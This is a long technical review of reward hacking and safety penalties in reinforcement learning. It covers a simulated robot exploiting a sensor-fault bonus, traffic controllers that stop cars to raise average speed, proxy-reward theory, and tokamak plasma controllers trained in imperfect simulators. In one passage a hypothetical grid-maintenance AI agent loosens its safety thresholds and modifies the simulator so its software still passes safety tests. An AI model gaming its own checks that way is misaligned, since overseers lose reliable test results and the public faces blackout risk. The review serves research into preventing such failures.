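Penalties and terminations depend on measuring the violation correctly. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested what happens when a sensor fault turns a violation into a reward. They used Ant, a standard simulated four-legged robot that is rewarded for moving forward and keeping a healthy posture, and penalized for motor effort and contact force. They added a fault that gives the robot a bonus of ten times the total contact force whenever that force exceeds 400 and the forward speed exceeds 3.5.

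The fault imitates a problem with real legged robots. Hard footfalls can saturate a robot's accelerometers, which inflates the speed reading and therefore any reward based on speed.

In *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Robust Locomotion using Demonstrations from Trajectory Optimization* (2021), a legged robot trained without a penalty on contact force hit the ground hard on every landing, which could damage a real machine. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) penalises the force on a four-legged robot's feet to prevent such damage.

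With the fault in place, an impact just above the threshold earns a reward of about 4,000, while the robot's speed earns about 3.5 on the same step. A designer could try to cancel the bonus with a penalty of w per unit of force, but hard impacts would still earn a net reward unless w exceeded 10. At w = 10, a gentle footfall with a force of 50 would lose 500, over a hundred times the reward for running at that speed, so a penalty large enough to cancel the fault would far outweigh the reward for walking.

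Random movements are unlikely to trigger the fault, because they rarely combine high speed with hard impacts. The robot probably discovered it later, as it learned to run. Opryshko and colleagues trained the robot ten times with TD3, a standard algorithm, and measured its reward excluding the bonus. On average, it scored lower than a robot that never received the bonus. They suspect that seeking hard impacts kept it from learning a stable gait.

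### Screening what the robot learns from

To fix this, they check each suspicious step before the robot learns from it. They first collect data from random movements and train a network to predict the reward for each step. Random movements rarely trigger the fault, so the network learns to predict the reward without the bonus.

Later, whenever the observed reward for a step differs from the prediction by 2 or more, the algorithm makes two copies of the current policy. It trains one copy with that step and the other without it, runs both in the simulator, and scores them using the predicted rewards. If the copy trained with the step scores lower, the algorithm discards the step and restarts the run.

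On Ant, robots trained this way did about as well as those that never received the bonus, but training took 206 minutes instead of 68.

A simpler method did equally well on average. The researchers stopped updating the prediction network after the random phase and trained the robot on the network's predictions instead of the observed rewards. In one of the ten runs, the policy exploited errors in the network, so its predicted return rose far above anything achievable while its true performance collapsed. Three of the ten runs finished below the worst run without the bonus, as did two of the screened runs, but that difference is too small to mean much. Most of the benefit on Ant seems to come from the clean early data. Screening made a clear difference in a grid-world task where the network had not learned the true reward from the early data.

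In another grid world, the researchers tried giving the suspicious steps a large penalty instead of discarding them, but this worked less well. The penalised steps stayed in the training data and discouraged the copies from learning the bad behaviour, so the algorithm had more trouble recognising it.

The remedy also works only if the fault is absent from the early data. If the force sensor gives wrong readings during ordinary walking, the network learns the wrong reward and the screening does not catch the fault. The Ant tests ran the copies in the true simulator, and a real robot has no equivalent.

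### Cars that never merge

A sensor can work perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained controllers on nine flawed proxy rewards in four simulated tasks. They varied the controllers' capability, mainly by changing the size of their neural networks. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the task.

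In one task, cars joined a highway from a ramp. Simulated human drivers controlled most of the cars, and the policy set the acceleration of the rest. The true objective was to keep commutes short and acceleration gentle, but the proxy used average speed in place of commute time. Policies with smaller networks merged their cars and slowed the highway traffic slightly, while those with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp.

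Suppose there are nine cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges, all ten drive at 20 metres per second. If it stops, the other nine can drive at 25, and the average speed of the ten rises to 22.5. The stopped car can lower the average speed by no more than its own share, but it adds to the average commute time for as long as it waits.

The table lists all nine proxies and what happened to the true reward as the networks grew.

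| Task | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell? | Suddenly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | – |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Health cost weighted too lightly | No | – |
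| Insulin | Health risk in place of money cost | Yes | No |
| Video game | Penalty for jerky movement too small | No | – |
| Video game | Extra penalty for shooting | No | – |

Four of the nine proxies did no harm as the networks grew, so a flawed proxy doesn't always fail. Pan and colleagues also varied capability in other ways. When they trained for longer on the video-game proxy that penalized jerky movement too little, the true reward rose and then fell. When they let the controller in the traffic simulator choose its acceleration more finely, the true reward fell while the proxy stayed about the same, so a designer watching only the proxy would have missed the drop.

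Testing small networks gives little warning of these sudden falls. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. For the proxy that made cars stop on the ramp, their best detector gave a bad policy a higher anomaly score than an acceptable one 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### The price of insulin

The insulin controller received a noisy glucose reading every five minutes and chose a dose for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. It was trained to reduce a medical score for the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, which served as a proxy for the true objective, the expected cost of treatment, including insulin and hospital visits. Controllers with larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin, and the total cost went up.

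Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. A controller that gives ten extra units a day must prevent one visit about every fourteen months to offset the cost of the extra insulin.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on the patient. Pan and colleagues had in mind a patient who can't easily afford treatment, but one willing to pay for lower risk would prefer the larger network. The insulin result is therefore weaker evidence of harm than the traffic result, where the car on the ramp never arrives.

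### Penalising unfamiliar behaviour

Later researchers tested remedies in the same simulators. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) roughly reverses the roles in the insulin task, so that the true reward is the patient's health and the proxy prioritizes saving money on insulin.

They start from a *base policy*, a way of operating the system that already works acceptably. A reward function is a proxy if it correlates with the true reward under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Average speed is a proxy in the traffic task because higher speeds go with shorter commutes when cars drive much as humans do. The correlation breaks down once cars stop on the ramp indefinitely, which human drivers hardly ever do.

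Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the gain in true reward over the base policy:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²) )

Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy, and r is the correlation. The term χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the two policies differ in the situations they reach and the actions they take. For each pair of situation and action, the frequency under the new policy is divided by the frequency under the base policy. χ² is the average of this ratio over the pairs that occur under the new policy, weighted by how often they occur, minus 1.

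Suppose a car is stopped on the ramp 1% of the time under the base policy and 50% under the new one, with all other situations keeping their relative frequencies. Then χ² is about 24. If r = 0.8, the proxy has to improve by about 3 standard deviations before the formula guarantees any true gain. If the base policy never stops a car there, χ² is infinite and no improvement in the proxy is enough for the formula to guarantee a true gain.

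This suggests subtracting a multiple of √χ² from the proxy as a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour. The table gives the median true reward, in thousands, over five training runs.

| Training | Traffic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, with a penalty for unfamiliar actions | −1.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy, with a penalty for unfamiliar situations and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 |
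| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 |

In both tasks, the penalty on situations and actions together closed about 85% of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward. Penalising unfamiliar actions alone didn't help the insulin patient, because doses that are each only slightly smaller than usual can let glucose drift far outside the healthy range over many doses.

These figures are for the best of several penalty weights, and choosing the best one required the true reward. The formula gives a recommended weight, but that weight depends on r, and a designer who can't measure the true reward can only estimate r.

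Opryshko and colleagues object that a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour also discourages improvement. In four grid worlds they compared an ideal policy, a safe but mediocre one and one that exploited the reward. In many cases no penalty weight gave the ideal policy the highest score. They scored finished policies instead of training new ones with Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm, so the test shows a weakness in the objective but not how often it would arise in training.

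Replacing the penalty with a constraint doesn't avoid the measurement problem either, because a budget on contact force would fail if the force sensor were broken, just as a penalty would.

### When two rewards can disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy can be safe however the training goes. They call two reward functions *hackable* if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. In symbols, with J₁ and J₂ for the expected returns, there are policies π and π′ such that

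J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Their main result covers the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random. On that set, two reward functions are hackable unless they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

An example with made-up returns shows why randomness matters.

| Policy | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 10 | 10 |
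| Middle | 8 | 2 |
| Worst | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss between best and worst | 5 | 5 |

The first three policies come in the same order under both rewards. The coin toss scores higher than the middle policy under the proxy and lower under the true reward. To rule out every such reversal, the proxy has to match the spacing of the true returns as well as their order, and then it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. (The coin toss picks a policy once, at the start. Skalse and colleagues need a longer proof for policies that randomise separately at each step.)

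If the designer allows only the first three policies, no reversal is possible. Skalse and colleagues prove that any finite set of policies has a useful proxy that causes no reversals, as long as at least two of the policies behave differently. An engineer choosing among a dozen fixed controllers could therefore use a proxy that is simpler than the true reward but never reverses its ranking of any two controllers.

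Restricting the set to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't rule out a reversal, because these policies can still vary slightly in every direction.

Simplifying a reward is risky even with a finite set of policies. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which are worth 1, 1.5 and 3 to the owner. If the robot earns 1 for each room it cleans, cleaning the attic and bedroom scores more than cleaning only the kitchen, although the owner prefers the clean kitchen. If the kitchen were worth only 2, the simplified reward would never rank a less valuable set of rooms above a more valuable one.

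A hackable penalty may still be harmless. Take the pump that can burst, and suppose it can also switch off for a step and earn nothing. With a penalty weight of 0.6, a step above the pressure limit earns 0.9, more than switching off. In reality, the expected loss from a burst is 4.95, so switching off is better. The mistake doesn't matter while normal pressure is available, because normal pressure is best under both rewards. But if a blockage leaves only high pressure or switching off, the controller will choose high pressure.

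Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict because it counts reversals that may never occur in training. They recommend treating a learned reward as a way to find a policy in a controlled setting, and validating that policy before using it.

### Why the true reward often rises first

Training on a flawed proxy can help for a while and then do harm, as in the video game. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, a blog post about a paper for a 2024 conference, gives a geometric explanation. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.)

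Suppose a machine divides each hour between two jobs and idling. An hour on the first job has a proxy value of 2 and a true value of 1, while an hour on the second has a proxy value of 1 and a true value of 3. If the machine starts idle, it raises the proxy fastest by adding time to both jobs in a ratio of two to one. The hour is full when it spends 40 minutes on the first job and 20 on the second, for a true value of 1.67. After that, it can raise the proxy only by moving time from the second job to the first. It ends up spending the whole hour on the first job, which lowers the true value to 1.

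The post therefore suggests stopping training as soon as more of it might reduce the true reward. To do this, the designer must know roughly how much the proxy's direction can differ from the true reward's. The post acknowledges that stopping early can give up a lot of reward, and one commenter expects the method to stop too early to be useful.

Another commenter argues instead that proxies mostly fail because they track the goal well in familiar conditions and not at all elsewhere. Ant has this kind of fault, since its bonus is zero until force and speed both cross their thresholds, and then it is far larger than the rest of the reward.

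### Fixed objectives and highly capable systems

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe, because specifying a safe objective would take an impractical amount of information.

Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI agent that maintains the software for a power grid. It earns reward for reducing the number of outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then modifies the simulator so that its software still passes the tests. Both parts of the reward improve, while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. A designer could patch this fault, but they argue that there are too many possible faults to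 list in advance.

Their theorem puts a lower limit on the information about the true reward that a safe proxy must contain:

bits ≥ (1/p) × [ v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q)) ]

Here v is the lowest acceptable value, on a scale where the true reward never exceeds 1. The value q is roughly the average the agent would produce by pursuing an objective unrelated to what people want, plus half a standard deviation. The *attainability* p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome.

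With v = 0.5 and q = 0.01, the bracket is about 2.3 bits. The proxy then needs at least 2.3 billion bits if p is one in a billion, but at least 2.6 bits if p is 0.9. This minimum therefore depends heavily on p and on how rare safe outcomes are.

The theorem rests on several assumptions, and most of them fit a narrow controller poorly.

One assumption is that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. In the simulated reactor from *PC-Gym*, however, 325 kelvin is about as good as 325.1, and two numbers define the whole safe band. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem for groups of equally good outcomes, where p is the chance of reaching some outcome in a chosen group. They argue that p stays tiny for the grid agent, assuming that similar outcomes are either all attainable or all out of reach. In the reactor, a good controller can nearly always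 produce some temperature history that stays within the band, even if it can't produce a given one. So p is close to 1, and the theorem requires only a few bits. This doesn't prove that a simple reward is safe, because the theorem gives only a minimum.

The theorem also assumes that the proxy contains no information about the environment beyond what is in the true reward. Engineers usually break this assumption by watching the machine and revising the reward, as nearly all the experts Booth and colleagues surveyed did.

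Marklund and colleagues have in mind systems for which random behaviour is useless but harmless, such as a humanoid robot with an untrained network, which falls over and lies there. An insulin pump that gives random doses, however, could kill its patient. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), by the same researchers, instead uses the value attained when nobody deploys an agent as one of its two reference points. This suits the insulin pump better, because the comparison is then with the patient's existing treatment.

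Finally, the agent in the theorem knows its environment and finds the best policy for it. A typical robot controller learns in a simulator, which may leave out relevant physics, and then runs without further learning. Marklund and colleagues list systems that no longer learn as an open question.

A narrow controller also has fewer ways to do harm. A reactor controller that only sets the temperature of the cooling water can't loosen its own alarm thresholds the way the grid agent does. The harm can still be severe, since an insulin pump can kill someone through dosing alone.

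Marklund and colleagues' main remedy is to limit the agent's capability, for example by stopping training early or keeping the policy close to a known one. They prove that, under a mild condition, some proxy with very little information can improve on the best uninformed policy if the agent optimises it only to a limited extent. A designer can't tell from the proof where to stop. In Pan and colleagues' merging task, the smaller networks let the cars merge, but a designer who looked only at average speed would have chosen a larger one.

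## Plasma control in fusion machines and penalties computed in a simulator

A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a hot, electrically charged gas, away from its walls. A controller shapes the plasma by setting the voltages on coils around the vessel. Physicists often want a tall, narrow plasma because it keeps its heat better, but such a plasma drifts up or down unless the controller corrects it within milliseconds. If the controller fails, the plasma can collapse suddenly. This collapse, called a *disruption*, can damage the machine.

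An untrained controller can't practise on a machine like this. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, therefore trained their controllers entirely in a simulator, then ran them on the TCV tokamak in Lausanne without further training. Ten thousand times a second, a small neural network read 92 magnetic and electrical measurements and set the voltages of 19 coils.

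The controllers worked. In one demonstration, the researchers aimed to keep the plasma's current within 5 kiloamperes of its target and its boundary within 2 centimetres, and the typical errors were 0.62 kiloamperes and 0.75 centimetres.

The simulator computes the currents in the coils and the balance between magnetic force and pressure in the plasma. It does not model how heating changes the pressure and current inside the plasma. Felici (2022), in *Control of tokamak plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a set of slides about the project, adds that the underlying code leaves out magnetic iron parts and currents in the thin layer outside the plasma's boundary. Every penalty the controller received during training was computed from this simplified plasma. Nothing computes a reward on the real machine, so the controller stays within a limit only as far as its training prepared it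 to.

### Penalties that end a simulated run

Degrave and colleagues score each step by how closely the plasma matches its targets, scaling the scores so that a perfect match earns 0.01 per step, or 100 per second. If the plasma or a coil breaks certain limits, the simulated run stops and the controller receives a large negative reward. The limits include a maximum coil current and a minimum *edge safety factor*. This factor falls as the magnetic field lines at the plasma's edge twist more tightly, and the plasma becomes unstable if they twist too tightly.

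According to Felici, a run also stops if the plasma strays too far from its target or the simulator fails to solve its equations. The simulator takes five short steps for every command and checks the conditions at each step, so a violation that starts and ends between commands still stops the run.

Without the negative reward, ending the run would be a weak deterrent, because each step earns at most 0.01 and, with a discount factor of 0.99, all future reward is worth at most 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. Discounting also weakens the penalty for later violations. A penalty of 100 for a violation 100 milliseconds ahead would count as only 0.004, less than half of what a single good step earns.

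A coil's current may climb towards its limit for longer than that. This could be why the reward also includes terms for the currents in some of the coils, since such terms can affect the reward long before a coil reaches its limit. Felici lists these terms along with a penalty for voltages outside the permitted range.

### Avoiding states that the simulator gets wrong

Degrave and colleagues knew that their simulator represented some conditions poorly. They used rewards and terminations to keep the controller away from those conditions, and called this *learned-region avoidance*.

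On TCV, for example, a coil's power supply can stick when the current reverses and the controller commands too little voltage. The supply then delivers no current for an extended time. The simulated power supply has a delay and a voltage offset but never sticks, so training on it does not teach a controller to avoid reversing the current slowly.

The researchers left the power-supply model as it was and penalized currents near zero in the reward. A controller that has to reverse a current then loses less reward if it crosses zero quickly. For example, if the penalty applied within 50 amperes of zero, a current changing by 10 amperes per step would be penalized for ten steps, and one changing by 50 amperes per step for two. A faster change needs a higher voltage, which also keeps the real supply from sticking. The trained controller raised its voltages when a current changed direction, and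 it avoided stuck coils on the real machine.

Here a penalty successfully replaced a consequence that the simulator left out, as the penalty on the pump was meant to. It helped that the engineers had already seen the fault on TCV and that the simulator computes coil currents well enough to show when the controller is getting close to it. Engineers cannot write such a term for a fault they have not noticed. The evidence is also limited to a demonstration, since Degrave and colleagues give no figures for how often coils stuck with and without the term.

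### A stricter reward for the plasma's shape

Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, tried to make the TCV controllers more accurate by changing the reward for the plasma's shape. The original reward gave full marks for any error up to 0.5 centimetres and fell to 0.1 at 5 centimetres. The stricter one gave full marks only for a perfect match and fell to 0.1 at 2.5 centimetres. For a single distance x, both follow the formula

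reward = min( 1, 2 / (1 + 19^((x − good)/(bad − good))) )

where *good* is the error that earns 1 and *bad* is the error that earns 0.1.

| Shape error | Original reward | Stricter reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 cm | 1 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 cm | 1 | 0.71 |
| 1 cm | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| 2.5 cm | 0.43 | 0.10 |

A controller that reduces its error from 0.5 to 0.2 centimetres gains nothing under the original reward but 0.17 per step under the stricter one. Tracey and colleagues call the change reward shaping, but it replaces part of the reward instead of adding terms that cancel, so the theorem of Ng and colleagues doesn't cover it.

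In simulation, the change reduced the average shape error across five training runs from 0.567 to 0.201 centimetres on a simple task, holding a plasma steady for one second. The researchers then tested a controller trained with the stricter reward on TCV. They compared it with a baseline that used the same updated training software and with a controller that predated this work. The table gives the root-mean-square distance between the plasma's boundary and its target, in centimetres.

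| Controller | TCV shot | Error in the simulator | Error on TCV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older controller | 70362 | 0.688 | 1.209 |
| Updated baseline | 77621 | 0.350 | 0.698 |
| Stricter reward | 77501 | 0.178 | 0.863 |

The stricter reward halved the simulated error compared with the updated baseline, but the real error was 24% larger than the baseline's. The real error was about twice the simulated error for the baseline and nearly five times the simulated error for the controller with the stricter reward. Both new controllers still did better than the old one.

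This is weak evidence that the stricter reward made the real controller worse. There was only one shot of each kind, and the two differed by less than 0.2 centimetres, while the method for reconstructing the plasma's boundary after a shot is typically accurate to about 1 centimetre, according to Degrave and colleagues. There is stronger evidence that the simulated gain didn't carry over to the real machine, and Tracey and colleagues conclude that reducing the simulated error further would gain little for this task.

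The researchers suspect that the plasma's electrical resistance caused the error. During the shot, the resistance was near the edge of the range they had used in training, and the new controller may have coped with that less well. The error started small and grew, which fits a mismatch that builds up over time, but they present this explanation only as a hypothesis.

Results were more mixed on a harder task involving a "snowflake" plasma, which has two X-points close together. An *X-point* is a place where the part of the magnetic field that shapes the plasma drops to zero. After the researchers made the reward for X-point position stricter, the tracking error on TCV fell from 3.66 centimetres in an earlier shot to 1.74, a reduction of 52% (the paper's text gives 59.7%). In the simulator it fell to 0.27 centimetres.

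The real plasma then began to oscillate vertically and disrupted 0.58 seconds after the controller took over. The error of 1.74 covers only the time before control was lost. Losing control in the simulator would have brought a large penalty, and the controller had presumably learned to avoid this, since it tracked to within 0.27 centimetres there, but it still lost control of the real plasma.

### Why training favours errors in the simulator

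The simulated return of a controller is its real return plus an error. Training raises the sum, whichever part the increase comes from, so it favors controllers whose errors make them look better than they are. Even a simulator that is right on average will therefore tend to overrate the controller that training selects.

Suppose a simulator evaluates 100 controllers that would all score 80 on the real machine, and its errors are random with a standard deviation of 5. The best simulated score will be about 92 or 93, but that controller will still score 80 on the real machine. With 10,000 controllers, the best simulated score will be about 99, because a more thorough search finds larger errors.

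The same thing can happen to a limit. Suppose the simulator understates the current in one coil by 5% and overstates it in another by 5%. The first coil appears to be further below its limit than it is, so training shifts more of the load to it. A simulated current of 990 amperes, below a limit of 1,000, would then be about 1,040 amperes in reality, but the penalty would be zero throughout training, whatever its weight.

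*Reticulating Splines*, a blog post from a graduate course on feedback and learning, says that specialists in robust control have long warned about controllers fitted to quirks of a simulator, and that the danger exists even for simple linear systems. More capable controllers may fit those quirks more closely. Degrave et al. and Tracey et al. both used networks without memory on the machine, and warn that a network with memory could specialise in the simulator's dynamics.

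A controller doesn't always exploit a flaw in its training setup. To speed up training, Tracey and colleagues split a long run into shorter parts, each with its own starting state. They worried that the controller would drive its coil currents up quickly, because the currents would reset at the start of the next part. This didn't happen, and they think that also training on full-length runs prevented it. A controller trained this way performed as expected in a real shot.

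Training can also find an easy solution that is sound. When Degrave and colleagues specified only the plasma's position and current in the reward, the controller made a rounder plasma, which is easier to control because it doesn't have the vertical instability.

### A bound on the gap in total cost

A standard result in reinforcement learning, often called the simulation lemma, limits how far the real total cost of a controller can be from its simulated total cost. It uses the *total-variation distance*, d, between simulated and real transitions. (Here d is not a budget.) For a given state and action, the simulator and the real machine each assign probabilities to what happens next, and the distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. If it is at most d for every state and action, and no step costs more than c_max, then

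|real total cost − simulated total cost| ≤ γ · d · c_max / (1 − γ)²

The bound comes from comparing a simulated run and a real run that start in the same state and use the same controller. At each step, we can pair the outcomes so that the two runs separate with probability at most d. Once they separate, their remaining costs can differ by at most c_max/(1 − γ). They can separate at any step, and the discount weights on those steps sum to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying d by these two quantities gives the bound.

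With γ = 0.99, d = 0.001 and c_max = 1, the bound is 9.9, and the largest possible total cost is 100. An error of one part in a thousand per step can therefore change the total by almost a tenth of its range. The next table keeps d at 0.001 and varies the discount factor. Researchers used the first three values for three tokamaks, two of which are discussed below.

| Discount factor | Tokamak | Largest possible total cost | Bound on the gap |
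|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | DIII-D | 10 | 0.09 |
| 0.98 | HL-3 | 50 | 2.45 |
| 0.99 | TCV | 100 | 9.9 |
| 0.999 | – | 1,000 | 999 |

A smaller discount factor tightens the bound without making the machine safer, because it only gives less weight to later penalties, including those for a disruption. Steps also differ in length between machines, so the same d would mean different things on each. A one-second run on TCV has 10,000 steps, so with a 0.1% chance of separating at each step, the two runs would almost certainly separate before the end.

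The bound is also hard to use because d can be large even when the simulator is nearly right. If both the simulator and the machine are deterministic and their next states differ by a thousandth of an ampere, d is 1 and the bound gives no information. Noise lowers d by making the outcomes overlap. If each step adds random noise with a standard deviation of 100 amperes to a coil's current, a simulator whose average is wrong by 0.25 amperes has a d of about 0.001.

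Leaving an effect out of the simulator entirely usually makes d much larger. The pump with an unmodelled 5% chance of bursting has a d of at least 0.05, which gives a bound of 495 on a total that can't exceed 100.

The lemma also limits the loss from choosing a controller by its simulated return. If simulated and real returns differ by at most ε for every controller, the simulation may overestimate one controller's return by ε and underestimate another's by ε. The controller with the highest simulated return can then have a real return up to 2ε below the best controller's.

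### Penalties on currents that a learned model predicts

HL-3 is a tokamak in China whose power supplies allow each coil's current to cross zero only once. In *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) subtract 1 from the controller's reward for each coil whose current crosses zero more than once. If the penalty applies at every step after the second crossing, its discounted total can add up to as much as 50 per coil with their discount factor of 0.98.

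The currents in this penalty come from a neural network instead of physical equations. Wu and colleagues trained the network on records of 832 earlier discharges. It uses the last 30 milliseconds of data to predict the plasma's current, shape and position, and 18 coil currents, over the next millisecond. It then uses its own predictions as input for the following step. Training a controller takes 22 minutes on one graphics card. Tracey and colleagues estimated that the physics simulator for TCV needed about five hours to generate a one-second run during training.

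A learned model can make the penalty wrong without anyone noticing. If it predicts that a current stays at 5 amperes when it would fall to −5, the penalty does not count the zero crossing. Errors also build up when the model runs on its own output for hundreds of steps. Wu and colleagues reduced this buildup by gradually replacing recorded data with the model's own predictions during training.

The model is least reliable outside the range of its training data. After training on plasma currents of 300 to 600 kiloamperes, its prediction for a discharge that reached 700 kiloamperes was off by 152.6 kiloamperes. Adding two or four discharges at 700 kiloamperes to the training data cut the error by 90%, but someone had to run the machine at that current first. All the records also came from conventional controllers, so a learned controller that uses the coils differently may reach states that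 the records don't cover.

Wu and colleagues handled another limit separately, by clipping every voltage command so that it differs from the previous one by no more than 20 volts per millisecond. This is an *action filter*, a component outside the reward that alters a command before it reaches the machine. It uses only the last two commands, so errors in the learned model can't affect it. A zero crossing is harder to prevent this way because it depends on how the current responds to many voltages over time.

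In a first series of real tests, the learned controller ran for 100 milliseconds at a time, and the plasma often disrupted after the conventional controller took over again. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the conventional control, which was still under development. But the simulated runs did not include the return to conventional control, so the reward could not account for the state in which the learned controller left the plasma. In a later series with the same learned controller, improved conventional control and longer transitions, three shots of up to 400 milliseconds ended without disruptions.

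In the tests, a controller trained on a learned model held a real plasma. Wu and colleagues report no controller trained without the zero-crossing penalty, so the tests don't show how much the penalty contributed.

### Varying the simulated plasma

The usual defence against simulator error is to vary the simulator. Degrave and colleagues drew three plasma parameters at random at the start of each simulated run: electrical resistance, pressure, and a number describing how the current is distributed. They took the ranges from past experiments and didn't show the controller the values, so it had to learn actions that worked for all of them.

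This makes it harder for the controller to exploit one wrong value, because a strategy that works only at that value fails in most runs. But training still optimises the average reward across runs, so a rare failure may have little effect. Suppose a controller loses the plasma only when all three properties are in the worst 5% of their ranges. If the properties vary independently, this happens in one run out of 8,000. Even a penalty of 100 lowers the average by just 0.0125 per run, about the reward for one good step.

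On a real machine, the properties may not vary independently. For example, impurities that cool the plasma both raise its resistance and lower its pressure, so a combination that is rare in training could be common in practice. *Reticulating Splines* describes a related result from robust control, in which treating the errors as independent makes an unstable system look stable.

Experiments on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, show how much variation can help and where it stops helping. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) trained controllers for its 18 shaping coils. The reward was based on how far the plasma's boundary, centre and X-point were from their targets, and had no term for coil currents. A simulated run ended if the plasma was more than 16 centimetres off target.

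When training the first controllers, the researchers varied the starting temperature of the plasma. *Advanced Magnetic Plasma Control Enabled by Reinforcement Learning*, a conference paper by Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues on the same work, reports that the range was wider than DIII-D's usual operating range. But the simulator left out the particle beams that heat the real plasma, so even simulated plasmas that started hot cooled during every run, and the controllers never trained on one that stayed hot.

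In a real shot with strong heating, one of these controllers kept the plasma's centre on target, but the outer boundary moved much closer to the wall. Subbotin and colleagues traced this to higher pressure and 15% lower total coil currents, which together let the plasma expand. The reward used in training already penalised this kind of shape error. A heavier penalty would probably not have helped, because the controller had learned which currents suited a cooling plasma.

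For the next controllers, the researchers took measured temperature and density profiles, multiplied them by a random factor of up to 4, and held them constant during each run. These controllers kept the boundary within 1.5 centimetres of its target and the centre within 1 centimetre, and changes in heating had no visible effect on the plasma's position.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new treatment of temperature, because the new controllers also used different reference shots and more starting states than one of the old ones. However, another old controller used nearly as many starting states as the new ones and still drifted under heating, so the new treatment of temperature is the most likely reason for the improvement.

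The remaining error was in the position of the X-point, which over 11 shots was typically off by 0.4 centimetres horizontally but by as much as 4 centimetres vertically. Its height depends on how the current is distributed near the plasma's edge, and the training didn't control that distribution. Scaling the temperature by a factor of 4, or 40, could not have prepared the controllers for a different edge current.

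### Robust constrained learning

*Robust constrained learning* replaces the average over simulated machines with the worst case. The designer chooses a set of possible models and asks for the controller with the highest worst-case return, provided that its total cost stays within the budget under every model in the set:

maximise min over P of E_P[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to max over P of E_P[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ budget

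Here P is one of the models, and E_P is the average over runs under that model. Suppose the budget is 25 and the set contains three values of the plasma's resistance.

| Total cost | Low resistance | Medium | High | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller A | 2 | 3 | 40 | 15 | 40 |
| Controller B | 12 | 14 | 20 | 15.3 | 20 |

Both controllers are within the budget on average, so training on the average selects A if it earns more reward. The robust method rejects A because it goes far over the budget when the resistance is high. This kind of protection might have helped the TCV controller whose plasma was near the edge of the training range, if that range was wide enough.

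A robust controller gives up reward everywhere to be safe in a case that may never occur, and *Reticulating Splines* gives this as the reason people dislike robust control. The designer also has to choose the set of models. If the set is too small, it leaves out the real machine, and if it is too large, there may be no controller that meets the budget under all of its models.

A set of models built by varying parameters misses the same effects as ordinary parameter variation, because every model in the table uses the same equations with a different resistance. If none of them includes a power supply that can stick, the worst case doesn't either, and controller B could far exceed the budget on the real machine.

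A designer can instead define the set by distance, including every model whose transitions are within a total-variation distance d of the simulator's. The set then covers some effects that nobody has thought of, provided they are unlikely enough. At γ = 0.99 and d = 0.001, the bound guarantees that a controller with a simulated total cost of 15.1 or less will stay within a real budget of 25. If d is above about 0.0025, the allowance for error exceeds the budget, and the bound can't certify even a controller with no simulated cost.

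Even this set leaves out some effects. Its models only change the probabilities of states that the simulator can represent. If those states don't record whether a power supply is stuck, no model in the set can keep it stuck for the next hundred steps. The cost function must also include the harm. If it includes only coil currents, damage to the vessel adds nothing to the computed cost under any model.

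For these reasons, Degrave and colleagues advise adding a separate protection layer, such as a simpler fallback controller or an interlock, if a tokamak can't tolerate certain disruptions. Their controllers learned to avoid disruptions in simulation, but that doesn't guarantee they will avoid them on the real machine.

Subbotin and colleagues suggest treating any plasma outside the range of the training variations as a fault and having protection take over. This works for heating power, which the operators set, but is harder for the temperature and pressure inside the plasma, which a tokamak can rarely measure in real time.

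## Robot rewards written by language models

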